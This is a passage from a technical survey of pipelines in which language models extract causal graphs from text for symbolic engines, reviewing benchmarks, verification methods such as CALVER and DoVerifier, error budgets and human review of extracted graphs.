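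Saklad and colleagues describe no human attempt at the task other than that economist's graph, so we don't know what score a careful reader would get on the whole benchmark. They had a second person copy 37 of the diagrams, which gave an F1 of 0.984, but this measures how accurately someone can copy a diagram, not how accurately they can extract a graph from a paper's text.

Accuracy depends far more on how explicitly the text mentions the variables than on how long the text is. F1 fell by about half from the most explicit papers to the least explicit, while long papers and large diagrams were at most slightly harder than short papers and small diagrams. Loops did not affect the scores, but they would matter for an engine that multiplies probabilities, and 90% of the diagrams contain at least one.

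### Correct arrows without evidence

A model can also output a correct causal link without finding it in the text. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, gave models about 20,000 posts from Hurricanes Irma and Harvey. The researchers built the reference graphs from a standard diagram of storm impacts, keeping only the links that official reports on each hurricane supported. The prompt listed the possible variables.

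Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.75. This F1 counts both variables and arrows, as in ReCITE. The models found only 37% to 57% of the arrows.

The researchers then switched off external search and replaced the posts with irrelevant ones. For Irma, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.58, compared with 0.71 on the real posts. It drew fewer arrows, but all of them were in the reference graph and must have come from prior knowledge. Grok refused to draw a graph for Harvey but drew one for Irma.

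A good extraction score on a familiar subject may come largely from the model's prior knowledge. That knowledge is least reliable in unusual cases, and people often want a graph of a particular text because its case is unusual.

### What goes wrong

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, propose a method for criticizing a model's causal reasoning, which requires turning that reasoning into a graph. To check this step, they audited the graphs that their parser extracted from 50 reasoning traces, the steps that models had written out while answering questions from CausalT5K. These are texts by models, not ordinary documents. The parser found 82% of the links, and 91% of the links it reported were correct, which gives an F1 of 0.86. But it handled only 28 of the 50 traces without a problem. The other 22 had one or more of these:

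| Problem | Traces |
|---|---|
| Link implied but not named | 14 |
| Invented link | 6 |
| Metaphor | 4 |
| Nested conditions | 3 |

In one trace about Germany's hyperinflation in the 1920s, the model implied a link without naming either of the variables it connects. It wrote that nobody could separate the effect of monetary policy from selection effects without a comparison to other possible policies. The parser found this link by searching for certain keywords, but it missed similar ones. In early tests, matching passages to known variables by meaning instead of exact words raised the share of links found by about 5 percentage points, but it also added false links.

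Invented links were rarer but can be worse, because nothing in the graph distinguishes them from real ones. Chang and Geng could catch four of the six by comparing them with a log of what happened after earlier interventions. A pipeline that has only the text can't make that comparison.

Their category also mixes the parser's mistakes with mistakes in the text it parses. In one trace, GPT-5.2 wrongly claimed that regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones, was evidence of a ceiling on people's ability. The audit counts the resulting link as invented, though the parser took it from a sentence GPT-5.2 had written.

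Metaphors and nested conditions would also make it harder to extract a causal graph in the factory example. A manager might call overtime "a double-edged sword", which suggests two opposing effects without specifying either. A memo might say that if the road closes, the part will be late, but only if it comes from the south. A single arrow from the road closure to the late part would leave out the condition that the part comes from the south.

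### What texts leave out

Most engines would need more than a list of causal links, even a perfect one. Researchers who evaluate aid programmes have long coded causal claims in interviews by hand, and they deliberately record very little. Causal Map's coding guide *Task 2* (2025) tells coders to record only that one thing causes another and who claimed it, not how strong the effect is, whether the cause is necessary, or how it interacts with other causes. According to the guide, people seldom mention these details, and analysts rarely agree about them from the text alone. The company says it codes thousands of documents a year and that even scientists mostly don't describe causes in this detail.

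A symbolic engine needs much of what these coders leave out.

When a model infers causal weights from the wording of a text, as in the maps by Panda and colleagues, the weights can only be rough. A plant manager who writes that overtime "badly" affects the machines could mean an extra 5% risk of a breakdown or an extra 20%, and overtime pays off at 5% but not at 20%. A single weight also can't describe some effects. Causal Map's guide gives the example of temperature, since both hot weather and extreme cold can ruin a harvest.

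Outside data can provide a partial check on an extracted graph. Kafantaris (2026), in *LLM for the development of FCM*, used Qwen2.5-32B to extract figures from hotel reviews, built a fuzzy cognitive map from them, and compared its predicted satisfaction with the reviewers' star ratings. The map for Greek reviews is a star, with the other concepts arranged around a single centre. Such a map could predict ratings well without representing how the causes affect one another.

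**Exclusivity.** The writer of a real memo might take for granted that the two suppliers never deliver on the same day. The output formats of ReCITE and the hurricane test contain only cause-effect pairs, so a model couldn't record this rule even if it detected it. A model could get a perfect score on both and still make all three typical errors.

**Common causes.** About 12% of the variables in ReCITE's diagrams don't appear in the text at all. Some of these may be common causes, which are especially easy to leave out because a text can describe how one thing causes another without mentioning them. In one audited trace, GPT-4 Turbo reasoned that the American government's programme to poison industrial alcohol during Prohibition put methanol in the alcohol, which killed drinkers. The parser extracted these links correctly. The reference graph also includes the intensity of enforcement, because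 stricter regions had both more poisoned alcohol and more desperate drinkers. The trace never mentioned enforcement, so no parser could have extracted it.

A text may say that a storm delayed production without saying how. In *Implicit Causal Graph Construction in Text via Chain Discovery*, Allein and Moens (2026) have models fill in the missing steps between a stated cause and its effect, and check the results against 1,560 cause-and-effect pairs that scientists have validated. The filled-in steps come from the model's prior knowledge, so they may be generally true without being what happened in the case described.

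### How well do models match hand coding?

Causal Map (2025) describes a study that compared GPT-4 with human coders on this simpler task. The texts were three interviews, about 15 pages in total, from an evaluation of an agriculture and nutrition programme. GPT-4 had to list every causal claim with the exact quotation. Human raters checked whether each link had the right cause and effect, expressed a causal claim, described something real and not hypothetical, and ran in the right direction. Of the 180 links, 84% met all four criteria. When GPT-4 was given a partial list of the human coders' labels, 87% of 172 links did.

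This is encouraging for a 2023 model, but the sample was small and the rating informal. The researchers couldn't measure recall properly because there is no single correct list of links. One coder may record "more food" as one cause, while another records three kinds of food separately. They could only compare the number of links. The detailed maps differed, but simplified maps of the most common links looked broadly similar. Coders may also disagree about whether "feeling good about the future" and "being confident about tomorrow" are the same thing. Pipelines face this merging problem too.

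### Claimed causes and real causes

An arrow in a hand-coded map, as in Axelrod's maps, records only a causal claim, and Causal Map leaves the evaluator to decide whether the link is real. A pipeline usually has no such step, so its engine calculates as if the link were real.

Claims in published research often go further than the evidence. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues used language models to analyse 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which compare people at one time and usually can't establish cause. They found causal language in 46% of the articles they reviewed, and the problem has grown substantially over two decades, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse*. *Narrative License*, the research group's University of Pennsylvania page, attributes most such wording to the appeal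 of a clear story and academic incentives, not fraud.

A pipeline could add an arrow for each of these claims even if it read the text correctly. Summarizing the articles with a model before extracting the graph could introduce more unsupported causal claims. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026), five language models sometimes removed hedges or added causal claims when summarizing articles that had reported only associations. Prompting the models to be cautious reduced the problem.

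Extracting from the original text would avoid this. The pipeline could also store the type of study behind each arrow, so that the engine, or a person checking the graph, could treat arrows based on surveys differently from those based on experiments.

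## Do pipelines answer better than the model alone?

A pipeline should beat the model alone when a problem needs more searching or exact arithmetic than the model can manage and the text contains everything the engine needs. Published comparisons mostly fit this expectation, but few run a complete pipeline on a causal text. Most test something close to it, such as a solver on logic puzzles, code on data tables, or a causal graph that the model then reasons over itself. Many also use models from 2024 or earlier, which struggled with calculations that the best models of late 2026 get right.

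### Solvers on logic problems

Three systems from 2023, Logic-LM, LINC and SatLM, have a language model translate a problem into formal statements, which a program then solves. Logic-LM can use several kinds of formal statement. LINC translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic, a formal language for statements about "all" and "some", and passes them to a theorem prover. SatLM has the model write constraints that stay close to the wording of the problem. These systems did well against the language models of their time, especially on artificial sentences that are easy to translate.

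*When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (He and Wang, 2025) tested whether the approach still helped a stronger model, GPT-4o from 2024. One test used Zebra puzzles, which describe a row of houses whose owners differ in features such as nationality and pet. The task is to work out from clues who lives where. With six houses and six features, there are about 10¹⁷ possible arrangements. A solver tries a value, works out what follows from it, and backtracks if the result contradicts a clue.

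GPT-4o either reasoned step by step or translated the problem into code, in Prolog (a logic programming language) or in Python with a solver library. Some prompts included a worked example with each sentence translated into a line of code.

| GPT-4o's method | Hard Zebra puzzles | Arithmetic with large numbers | EntailmentBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 8.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Prolog, no example | 15.0% | 71.3% | 27.4% |
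| Prolog, one example | 44.0% | 78.0% | not tested |
| Python solver, no example | 26.5% | 75.7% | not tested |
| Python solver, one example | 62.1% | 72.6% | not tested |

The solver raised GPT-4o's score on the hard puzzles from 8.9% to 62.1%, but two thirds of that gain appeared only when the prompt included the worked example. With the same help, CodeLlama-13B, a much smaller model, solved 20.0% of the hard puzzles, more than twice as many as GPT-4o did alone.

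The task in EntailmentBank is to show how a conclusion follows from facts stated in ordinary English, and translating the problems into Prolog made the results much worse. He and Wang attribute this to rules that ordinary English leaves unstated. If a memo says that the road was closed and the part was on a truck, a reader concludes that the part was late. A Prolog program can't derive that unless the model also writes a rule connecting the two facts.

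The size of the drop is less certain because the EntailmentBank prompt had no worked example, and adding one nearly tripled Prolog's score on the Zebra puzzles.

He and Wang conclude that a solver helps when a problem requires little implicit reasoning but a large search. The factory problem requires almost no search, and a real plant manager's memo would leave much for the reader to infer. By this rule, the need for search would not justify building a pipeline for such a memo, though the need for exact arithmetic still might.

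### Do stronger models still need the solver?

He and Wang tested no reasoning models. A model that can write out a long trial-and-error search should score much higher than 8.9% on hard Zebra puzzles without a solver. GPT-5.5 gained a lot from reasoning on CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals, which is some evidence for this.

Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025) provide more direct evidence in *Intermediate Languages Matter*. They gave seven models questions such as whether Fae is a carnivore, given that Fae is a cat and every cat is a carnivore. The harder questions needed five such steps. Each model answered alone, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and also translated the questions into four formal languages for a solver. The table gives results for five of the models.

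| Model | Alone, best run | With a solver, best run | With a solver, average by language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.8% | 93.2% | 6.8% to 54.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 100% | 59.8% to 72.9% |
| Ministral 8B | 86.6% | 100% | 35.0% to 75.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 77.3% to 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 99.8% | 100% | 68.2% to 84.1% |

Comparing only the best runs favors the solver because it had more attempts. Beiser and colleagues tried eight prompt styles on two sets of questions, which gave the solver 16 runs in each language, while the model alone had two runs for each method. A pipeline can easily go wrong if its builders choose an unsuitable language or prompt. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 6.8% with answer set programming, the logic language of the Clingo solver that Cora also uses, and 54.9% with a form of first-order logic.

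The solver could barely improve the two large DeepSeek models' answers to these questions, and an average translation made them much worse. The solver clearly helped the small models, though not all of them. An 8-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 87.4% alone and at most 69.8% with a solver.

A program may still do better than even a strong model on large searches. In ReplaySCM, a search program beat GPT-5.4. That program read the tables directly, so the result shows how much an engine could contribute, but not how well a pipeline would score if a model first had to translate a text for the engine.

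### Probabilities in a text

Two datasets from 2024, BLInD and QUITE, come closer to the factory problem. Their texts state probabilities, and the answer is a probability. In the BLInD experiments, language models either answered directly or translated the text into a formal representation, such as Python code or a ProbLog program like the one for the factory. QUITE adds variables with more than two values, such as the supplier in a plant with three suppliers, and premises that express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. In the QUITE experiments, systems built on a logic solver did better than language models alone at reasoning from cause to effect, reasoning from effect to cause, and explaining away.

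Both datasets predate the strongest reasoning models, whose results suggest that the pipelines' advantage has since narrowed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost perfect on the double-counting cases without a solver, so a probability calculator could hardly have improved their results. A calculator also would not have solved the versions that described the dependence in words, because someone must first turn the words into numbers.

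### Running code on data

Sometimes the user has a table of observations as well as a description. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalPitfalls, a benchmark for this case. Its 75 simulated datasets, each with more than 500 rows, contain traps like the heart drug that looks protective until one separates men from women. Ten models either answered from the raw data or wrote code to analyse it and interpreted the output.

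GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric. For the trap in the heart-drug example, an answer got full marks only if it identified the common cause, compared the groups correctly and explained why the overall figures are misleading. The scores are averages on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Raw data | With code |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 40.7 | 43.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
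| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.9 | 12.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.4 | 7.7 |

Code raised the stronger models' scores and lowered those of the weakest models, whose programs often failed to run. With one chance to debug, the weakest models returned to about their original scores.

The gains were largest where the main difficulty was comparing groups. On problems with a common cause or a biased selection of cases, GPT-4.1's score rose from 17.3 to 47.1 and o4-mini's from 41.4 to 62.0. But with code, o4-mini's score fell from 37.0 to 26.7 on working out which variable causes which, and from 57.7 to 50.0 on indirect effects.

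Each question came in five versions, each with fewer hints than the last. When the question included the common cause and an instruction to adjust for it, o4-mini did slightly worse with code. Without any hints, code nearly doubled its score, from 17.8 to 32.8. The program can't determine that a variable is a common cause, so the model presumably recognized it more often after seeing accurate summaries of the data.

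These results have a wide margin of error. GPT-4o's grades differed from those of three statistics students by 11% of the maximum score on average, which is as large as most of the gains from code. Averaging over many answers would largely cancel out random differences, but not a consistent preference for answers with neat statistics.

Du and colleagues also tested how far prior knowledge overrides data. They gave three models data showing that a drink was either beneficial or harmful, and presented the same data under the names "HealthPlus" and "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash always judged the drink by its name, even when the data contradicted it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the drink was beneficial in all four combinations of name and data, so it was wrong in the two where the data showed harm.

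### Causal graphs without a symbolic engine

Several systems extract a causal graph but leave the reasoning to the language model. In *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models*, Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues (2024) had a model extract the graph and then work out each variable from its direct causes, one at a time. They tested this on CLadder's fixed-rule counterfactuals, where guessing scores 50%.

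GPT-4o scored 52.3% with the graph it had extracted and 60.5% with the correct graph. The errors that remained with the correct graph had to come from the calculation. In one question, a person gets a high salary if they drink coffee or if an unobserved factor is active. The person drinks coffee and the factor is inactive, so the salary is high. GPT-4o answered that it was low because it treated "or" as "and".

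A symbolic engine given the rule "salary = coffee or factor" would not make this error, so it would help here if the model can copy a rule into the engine more reliably than it can apply the rule itself.

Gendron and colleagues published no score for GPT-4o alone on these questions. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 scored 59.8% alone and 62.3% with CausalCoT, the six-step prompt, so extracting a graph gave no clear advantage. Later, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned on scored 94.0% on the same type of question without a pipeline.

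They also applied the method to news articles about the oil price, for which nobody knows the correct answers. One article described how the pandemic and an oil price war had pushed Malaysia's main stock index down to about 1,281. The researchers asked what would have happened with a mild pandemic and no change of government. GPT-4o predicted an index of 1,580 and Llama 3.1 predicted 1,500. Their answers rested on opposite assumptions about whether the pandemic was about to end, but both predicted a better economy. That agreement is weak evidence, because almost anyone would guess that share prices would have been higher in a milder pandemic.

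TCR-Agent, the system that extracts dated events and lets a program edit the graph, produced a larger gain on a newer model. Yang and colleagues tested it in 2026 on their own benchmark of questions about long, complicated sequences of events. GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% alone, 59.2% with the best competing prompting method, and 70.4% with TCR-Agent.

The graph accounts for only part of that gain. The system still scored 63.1% without the program that turns the extracted events into an ordered, loop-free graph, and 67.5% without the module that edits the graph for "what if" questions. Other parts, such as a scratchpad for date calculations, also contributed.

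In Yang and colleagues' pipeline, the final step, in which the model compares the graph with the original text, added about 5 points. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, by contrast, GPT-4o lost its whole gain when it was given the story again. Yang and colleagues used a newer model and explicitly told it to check and correct the graph, and either difference could explain the different results.

Yang and colleagues also classified the mistakes in 200 answers per method from a small model, Qwen3-8B. TCR-Agent made far fewer errors about dates and broken causal chains than the competing methods. But 13.0% of its answers applied a rule wrongly, almost the same as the 13.8% for the best competing method. One would expect this, because TCR-Agent gives the model a better graph but still leaves the deduction to it.

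### A test with opposing paths

*Causal-Audit* (Lan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the only system in these comparisons that explicitly weighs opposing effects. Its test questions name a cause and an outcome and ask whether the cause makes the outcome more or less likely. The questions include no text to extract a graph from, so the language model builds one from its prior knowledge. It proposes effects of the cause, then effects of those effects, until it reaches the outcome.

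The model then rates how believable each arrow is. A program multiplies the signs along each path. When the paths disagree, it doesn't return a question mark, as Wellman's rules would, but adds up the ratings of the positive paths (W⁺) and the negative paths (W⁻) and picks the side with the larger total:

confidence = |W⁺ − W⁻| / (W⁺ + W⁻) × log(1 + number of paths)

If the confidence is low and the model's own answer differs from the program's, the model's answer wins.

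These ratings measure how sure the model is that a link exists, not how strong the effect is. In the overtime example, overtime obviously both lengthens the day and wears out machines, so the two totals would be nearly equal and the system would return the decision to the model. If the model were much surer of one link than the other, the program would choose that side, whether overtime raised the breakdown risk to 10% or to 16%. The system can only answer "more" or "less", so it can't report that the net effect is unknown.

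Lan and colleagues report large gains for small models. On 212 science questions, Mistral 7B rose from 31.1% alone to 65.1% with the pipeline, Ministral 3 8B from 44.3% to 60.4%, and Llama 3.1 8B from 56.1% to 67.9%. However, the correct answers are split about evenly between "more" and "less", so Mistral and Ministral alone did worse than random guessing. Something in the questions or the prompt must have misled them systematically, and part of the gain may come from removing that problem.

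The scores are also the best of several attempts. Llama's 67.9% is the highest score from the 12 settings that the researchers tried on the same benchmark, and the lowest was 62.3%.

A second set of questions, about symptoms and diseases, has a more basic flaw. The questions ask what would happen if somebody changed a symptom, but the answer key records only whether patients with the symptom have the disease more often. By that logic, bringing down a fever would make the patient less likely to have flu, so a system that understood the difference between observing a symptom and changing it would lose marks.

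### Checking every answer instead of trusting one

A symbolic program can also check answers a model has already produced. The usual way to improve an unreliable model's answers is to ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (Vaidya, Jerzak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can fail when a question has more than one right answer.

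The worked example can be adapted to the factory. Suppose busy weeks affect both overtime and output, and the quality of the raw material affects output alone. Someone estimating the effect of overtime on output from past records has to adjust for busy weeks. Adjusting for raw material as well is also correct, but adjusting for breakdowns is wrong because overtime causes them.

Suppose a model answers the question eight times. It adjusts for breakdowns three times, for busy weeks twice, for busy weeks and raw material twice, and for nothing once. The four answers that include busy weeks are right, but they are split between two options, so the wrong answer, breakdowns, wins with three votes.

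When a question has several correct answers, voting can select a wrong one, and more attempts make this worse. If 60% of a model's answers are right but split evenly among four correct sets, each set gets 15% of the votes. If the other 40% all go to the same wrong answer, that answer will almost certainly win given enough attempts. With a perfect checker, one correct attempt is enough, and the chance of getting at least one in eight independent attempts is 1 − 0.4⁸, or more than 99.9%.

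The checker CALVER makes the model write each attempt in six parts: the graph, the question, the proposed method, a record of the derivation, the result and the final answer. A program scores each part without access to the correct answer. It applies the backdoor criterion to a proposed set of variables, recalculates any number, and checks that the final answer follows from the result. CALVER then picks the attempt with the highest score, or the earliest of them if there is a tie.

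On 126 problems that supplied the graph, CALVER chose a correct answer from eight attempts 42.1% of the time across several models. Voting did so 30.9% of the time, and a second language model acting as judge 27.4%. At least one of the eight attempts was correct in only 51.8% of cases, so no method of choosing among them could have scored higher.

CALVER clearly beats voting here, but its use of a symbolic program is odd. A standard algorithm could find a valid set of variables directly from the graph, without any attempts from a model. The checker and the grader also used the same rule on these problems, so CALVER was almost certain to do better than voting.

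DoVerifier, the symbolic checker mentioned earlier, gave a more independent test. The model made eight attempts at a formula for the effect of an intervention, and DoVerifier tried to derive them from the graph. Choosing the first formula it could prove raised accuracy on 240 problems from 49.6% for a single attempt to 80.0%. For the other 20%, DoVerifier could not prove any of the eight formulas.

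An answer can pass every check and still be wrong. In a separate test of whether one variable raised the probability of another, 51 of the 585 attempts that passed all six checks were wrong. In 45 of these, the true effect was so close to zero that the permitted rounding error of 0.02 could change its sign. The other six had adjusted for the cause itself. Vaidya and colleagues proved that two extra conditions rule out both kinds of error, and no wrong answer in the test met those conditions. Overtime in the factory would be a borderline case of the first kind, because it changes expected output by only about 1%.

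### One graph or many?

The most useful experiment for someone building a pipeline starts from text. Vaidya and colleagues made 80 causal graphs, each with a common cause and a variable that is tempting but wrong to adjust for. They described each graph in three ways, from most to least explicit: a text that named each arrow, a text that described the mechanisms, and a natural story with irrelevant details. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, had to find a set of variables to adjust for. It made eight attempts at each graph in each of three rounds, which gave 240 items for each kind of text.

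One method merged the graphs from the eight attempts into a single graph and solved the problem exactly, as a pipeline does. The other, CALVER, checked each attempt's answer against that attempt's own graph. The comparison covers the 153 items of each kind for which at least one attempt produced a graph that a program could read.

| Text | Exact graph recovery | Extract one graph and solve | Check each answer | Any of the eight answers correct |
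|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every arrow named | 61.0% | 92.8% | 83.7% | 92.2% |
| Mechanisms described | 67.4% | 96.7% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| Natural story | 17.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% | 88.2% |

On the two explicit kinds of text, extracting one graph and solving it was clearly better. Its accuracy was even higher than the share of items on which any of the model's attempts was correct, because the solver works out a new answer instead of choosing one of the model's answers. On the natural stories, the two methods were too close to tell which was better, with a 95% interval for CALVER's advantage of −4.6 to +9.2 points.

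Across all 240 items, exact graph recovery fell from 39% on the most explicit texts to 6% on the stories. The merged graph still gave the right answer for 83.7% of the usable stories, because a question about adjustment depends on only some of the arrows. Vaidya and colleagues prove that a graph can give the right answer even if almost every arrow is wrong, but that a single missing arrow, typically one from a common cause, can make the answer wrong.

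They recommend extracting one graph when the text is explicit and checking each answer when the model's readings differ. Their results support the first recommendation better than the second, because neither method was reliably ahead on the stories. The advice is also hard to follow. When the model misread a story, it usually did so the same way each time, so comparing the eight graphs would usually not reveal the error. The typical agreement between them was perfect on the explicit texts and still 0.92 out of 1 on the stories.

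Both methods did far better than the model alone. Over all 240 items, voting among Qwen's answers scored 37%, 29% and 30% on the three kinds of text, and CALVER scored at least 50 percentage points higher on each. But a 7-billion-parameter model has a lot of room to improve, and the experiment doesn't show whether a late-2026 reasoning model would need either method.

The benefit also depends on the form of the question. On CLadder and a similar yes-or-no benchmark, CALVER and voting scored within two points of each other, as Vaidya and colleagues had predicted, since correct votes can't split when there is only one correct answer.

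In logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, the benefit depended on how well Qwen translated the puzzle into formulas. Qwen wrote a formula for each person's statement, and a program checked the proposed solution against the formulas. This raised accuracy from 26% to 63% for puzzles with four people, but only from 22% to 38% for puzzles with five. The program could read Qwen's formulas for more than 92% of the puzzles of each size, but Qwen got every formula right in only 45% of the five-person puzzles.

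A stronger extractor would probably shift the comparison in the pipeline's favour. In a related test on published causal networks described in prose, the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo recovered the exact graph from 64% of natural stories, against 34% for Qwen. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on Leitch's short system descriptions. If a model can extract the graph from a story that reliably, the explicit-text rows of the table are a better guide than the last row to how well a pipeline using that model could do.

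## What does a pipeline cost, and when is it worth building?

Even a strong model occasionally makes extraction mistakes, and a single answer may depend on many extracted facts. For most texts, these mistakes are a bigger drawback than the money or computing time a pipeline requires. But a pipeline also produces a graph that people can inspect, correct and reuse.

### The error budget

Suppose an answer needs ten relations from a text, and the model extracts each one correctly 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is:

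0.95¹⁰ = 0.599

To get all ten items right 95% of the time, the model would need to be about 99.5% accurate on each. Items include numbers and combining rules as well as arrows. The overtime question has eight: four arrows, three numbers and the rule that a breakdown wipes out the day's output. At 95% accuracy on each, the model would get all eight right 66% of the time.

Measured accuracy is often below 95%. The parser that Chang and Geng audited found 82% of the links, and at that rate it would find all ten links 14% of the time. In *C²DLM* (2025), a language model made causal graphs for training another model, and two people rated the lists of causes about 93% correct, with half credit for a partly correct list. That rate would give a 48% chance of getting ten right. The raters checked whether each list made sense, which is an easier test than whether it matched a text.

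Multiplying the ten probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, but they probably cluster in confusing texts. In the table, the accuracy of each relation stays at 95% and only the spread of errors across texts changes.

| How the errors fall | All ten relations right |
|---|---|
| Never two in the same text | 50% |
| Independently | 60% |
| Mostly in one confusing text out of ten | 81% |
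| All ten relations wrong together, or none | 95% |

In the third row, the model gets 99% of relations right in ordinary texts and 59% in confusing ones. Concentrating the errors in the confusing texts raises the share of perfect graphs, but the graph of a confusing text is then almost certain to be wrong, usually in several places. This helps a builder who can tell which texts are confusing and send those to a person.

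### Confident answers from wrong graphs

An engine's answer looks the same whether its graph is right or wrong. *CC-RAG* (Parekh, Jiang and Han, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract causal links from documents and arrange them in a graph without loops. For a text about a fast-developing form of diabetes, the extracted links included that certain genes trigger the disease, that the disease makes diagnosis necessary, and that early diagnosis is critical for timely treatment. The system chained these links and concluded that the genes affect how promptly patients get treatment. With links drawn by human annotators, the answer was that the text gave too little information.

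Parekh and colleagues present this as a success because the system found a path that the annotators' graph lacked. But "makes necessary" and "is critical for" don't mean "causes", and having the genes doesn't get anyone treated sooner. Each link resembles something in the text, and the graph has no loops, so a check of the graph's form would find nothing wrong.

Such checks can miss most errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates engineering requirements into a formal language for statements about what happens over time. A program confirmed that 86% of the translations were satisfiable, meaning some sequence of events could make them true, but only 28% had the same meaning as the reference translation.

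### Do people catch errors in a graph?

A model working alone can be just as wrong as a pipeline, but the pipeline's graph shows exactly which claims an answer depends on. This helps only if people check those claims and find the false ones.

The best evidence that they do comes from *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 extracted causal graphs from traffic scenes, showing what made a car behave as it did. Human reviewers changed 46% of the 3,189 graphs. Most changes concerned whether something in the scene affected the car, and the most common was to reject a cause the model had proposed. The researchers then generated questions from the corrected graphs, audited 365 of them, and found errors in 0.82%. However, the reviewers could look at the scene itself, and causes are easier to see in traffic than in a memo.

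A graph may also be easier to check than prose. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, showed 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems, some as plain text and some as an interactive graph of the steps. Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the graph and 73.5% with the text. But nine of every ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%. Students' accuracy at locating the faulty step is more informative, and it was 85.2% with the graph and 66.1% with the text. Two interactive formats without a graph did nearly as well, and their differences from the graph weren't statistically significant. The benefit may therefore come from presenting the reasoning one step at a time.

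Plausible mistakes are harder to catch than absurd ones. In *Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning*, Constantinou, Kitson and Zanga (2024) asked 32 people to judge causal graphs made by experts, by algorithms that learn from data, and by GPT-4, which had seen only the names of the variables. People readily spotted the algorithms' absurd arrows, such as one from cannabis use to age. But they tended to mistake GPT-4's graphs for the experts' and the experts' for GPT-4's, and they rated GPT-4's as slightly more accurate than the experts' in all five subjects.

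Some reviewers also objected to arrows that experts had drawn. The experts' pandemic graph had an arrow from COVID-19 deaths to the uptake of second vaccine doses. One person took it for a typical language model error, and another thought no human could have produced the graph. The arrow is defensible, since news of deaths may persuade people to get vaccinated. Participants also lost interest as the graphs grew, answering 93% of the questions about the first subject, with nine variables, but only 45% about the last, with 56.

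Reviewers also accept more errors when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked AI-suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and bonus payments had no consistent effect. When participants had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they accepted more wrong suggestions. A reviewing tool should therefore make deleting an arrow as easy as approving it.

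It also matters who reviews the graph. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares studies of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Nine studies found the bias and four did not. All four had experts doing tasks from their own field, while most of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the result. A maintenance engineer would probably review the factory graph better than a contractor who has never seen the plant.

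Even an engineer may overlook a missing arrow, so one precaution is to have the engineer list the main causes before looking at the model's graph.

### What a graph cannot hold

**Feedback loops.** An engine that multiplies probabilities needs a graph without loops, so builders sometimes remove them. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) keeps only the more likely direction when a language model proposes links in both directions between two variables. *An Experiment on Using Bayesian Networks for Process Mining* (2015) drops the weakest arrow in each loop.

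Suppose the factory runs overtime on the day after every breakdown and on no other day. The long-run breakdown rate p then satisfies p = 0.05 + 0.11p, which gives 5.6%. If the builder drops the arrow from breakdowns to overtime, the engine returns 5%. This error is small, but the graph also no longer represents the tendency of breakdowns to follow one another. Giving each day its own variables preserves the loop, but a 30-day month then needs 270 variables instead of nine.

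A memo might say that a closed road makes the part late unless the plant has a spare. Suppose the rule is written in ordinary logic as "if the road closes, the part is late". If the road closed and the part was on time, those facts contradict the rule, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Answer set programming, which Cora's engine uses, can treat the rule as a default and withdraw the conclusion when the facts include an exception.

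Other engines have different limitations. Beiser and colleagues left their most natural set of problems out of the tests of answer set programming because the statements in those problems were practically impossible to encode in it. First-order logic could express those statements, but it has no probabilities.

If a word like "badly" could mean an extra breakdown risk of anywhere from 5 to 20 percentage points, an engine can calculate with the whole range. Expected output is then between 84 and 100.8 units with overtime, against 95 without it, so the engine should report that overtime could either raise or lower expected output. A pipeline that has to put a single number on the arrow in the causal graph hides this uncertainty.

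If a graph represents the suppliers' mutually exclusive deliveries as two separate yes-or-no variables with no arrow between them, an engine would calculate that both deliver on 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of days. The process-mining experiment handles such cases by adding an arrow between the exclusive events, with probabilities that rule out both happening. For the factory, that arrow would also mean that a northern delivery *prevents* a southern one, which the text doesn't say. If someone asked what would happen if the north were forced to deliver, the engine would base its answer on that assumption.

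### How much computing does the engine need?

Constantinou and colleagues' study includes an expert graph with 56 variables for estimating whether mentally ill prisoners will reoffend violently. The graph has only 95 arrows, but one variable has 17 direct causes. The probability table for a variable with n yes-or-no causes has 2ⁿ rows, so 17 causes need 131,072 rows, and more if some causes have more than two values. The whole model needs about 39 million probabilities, while the accompanying data set has 953 records.

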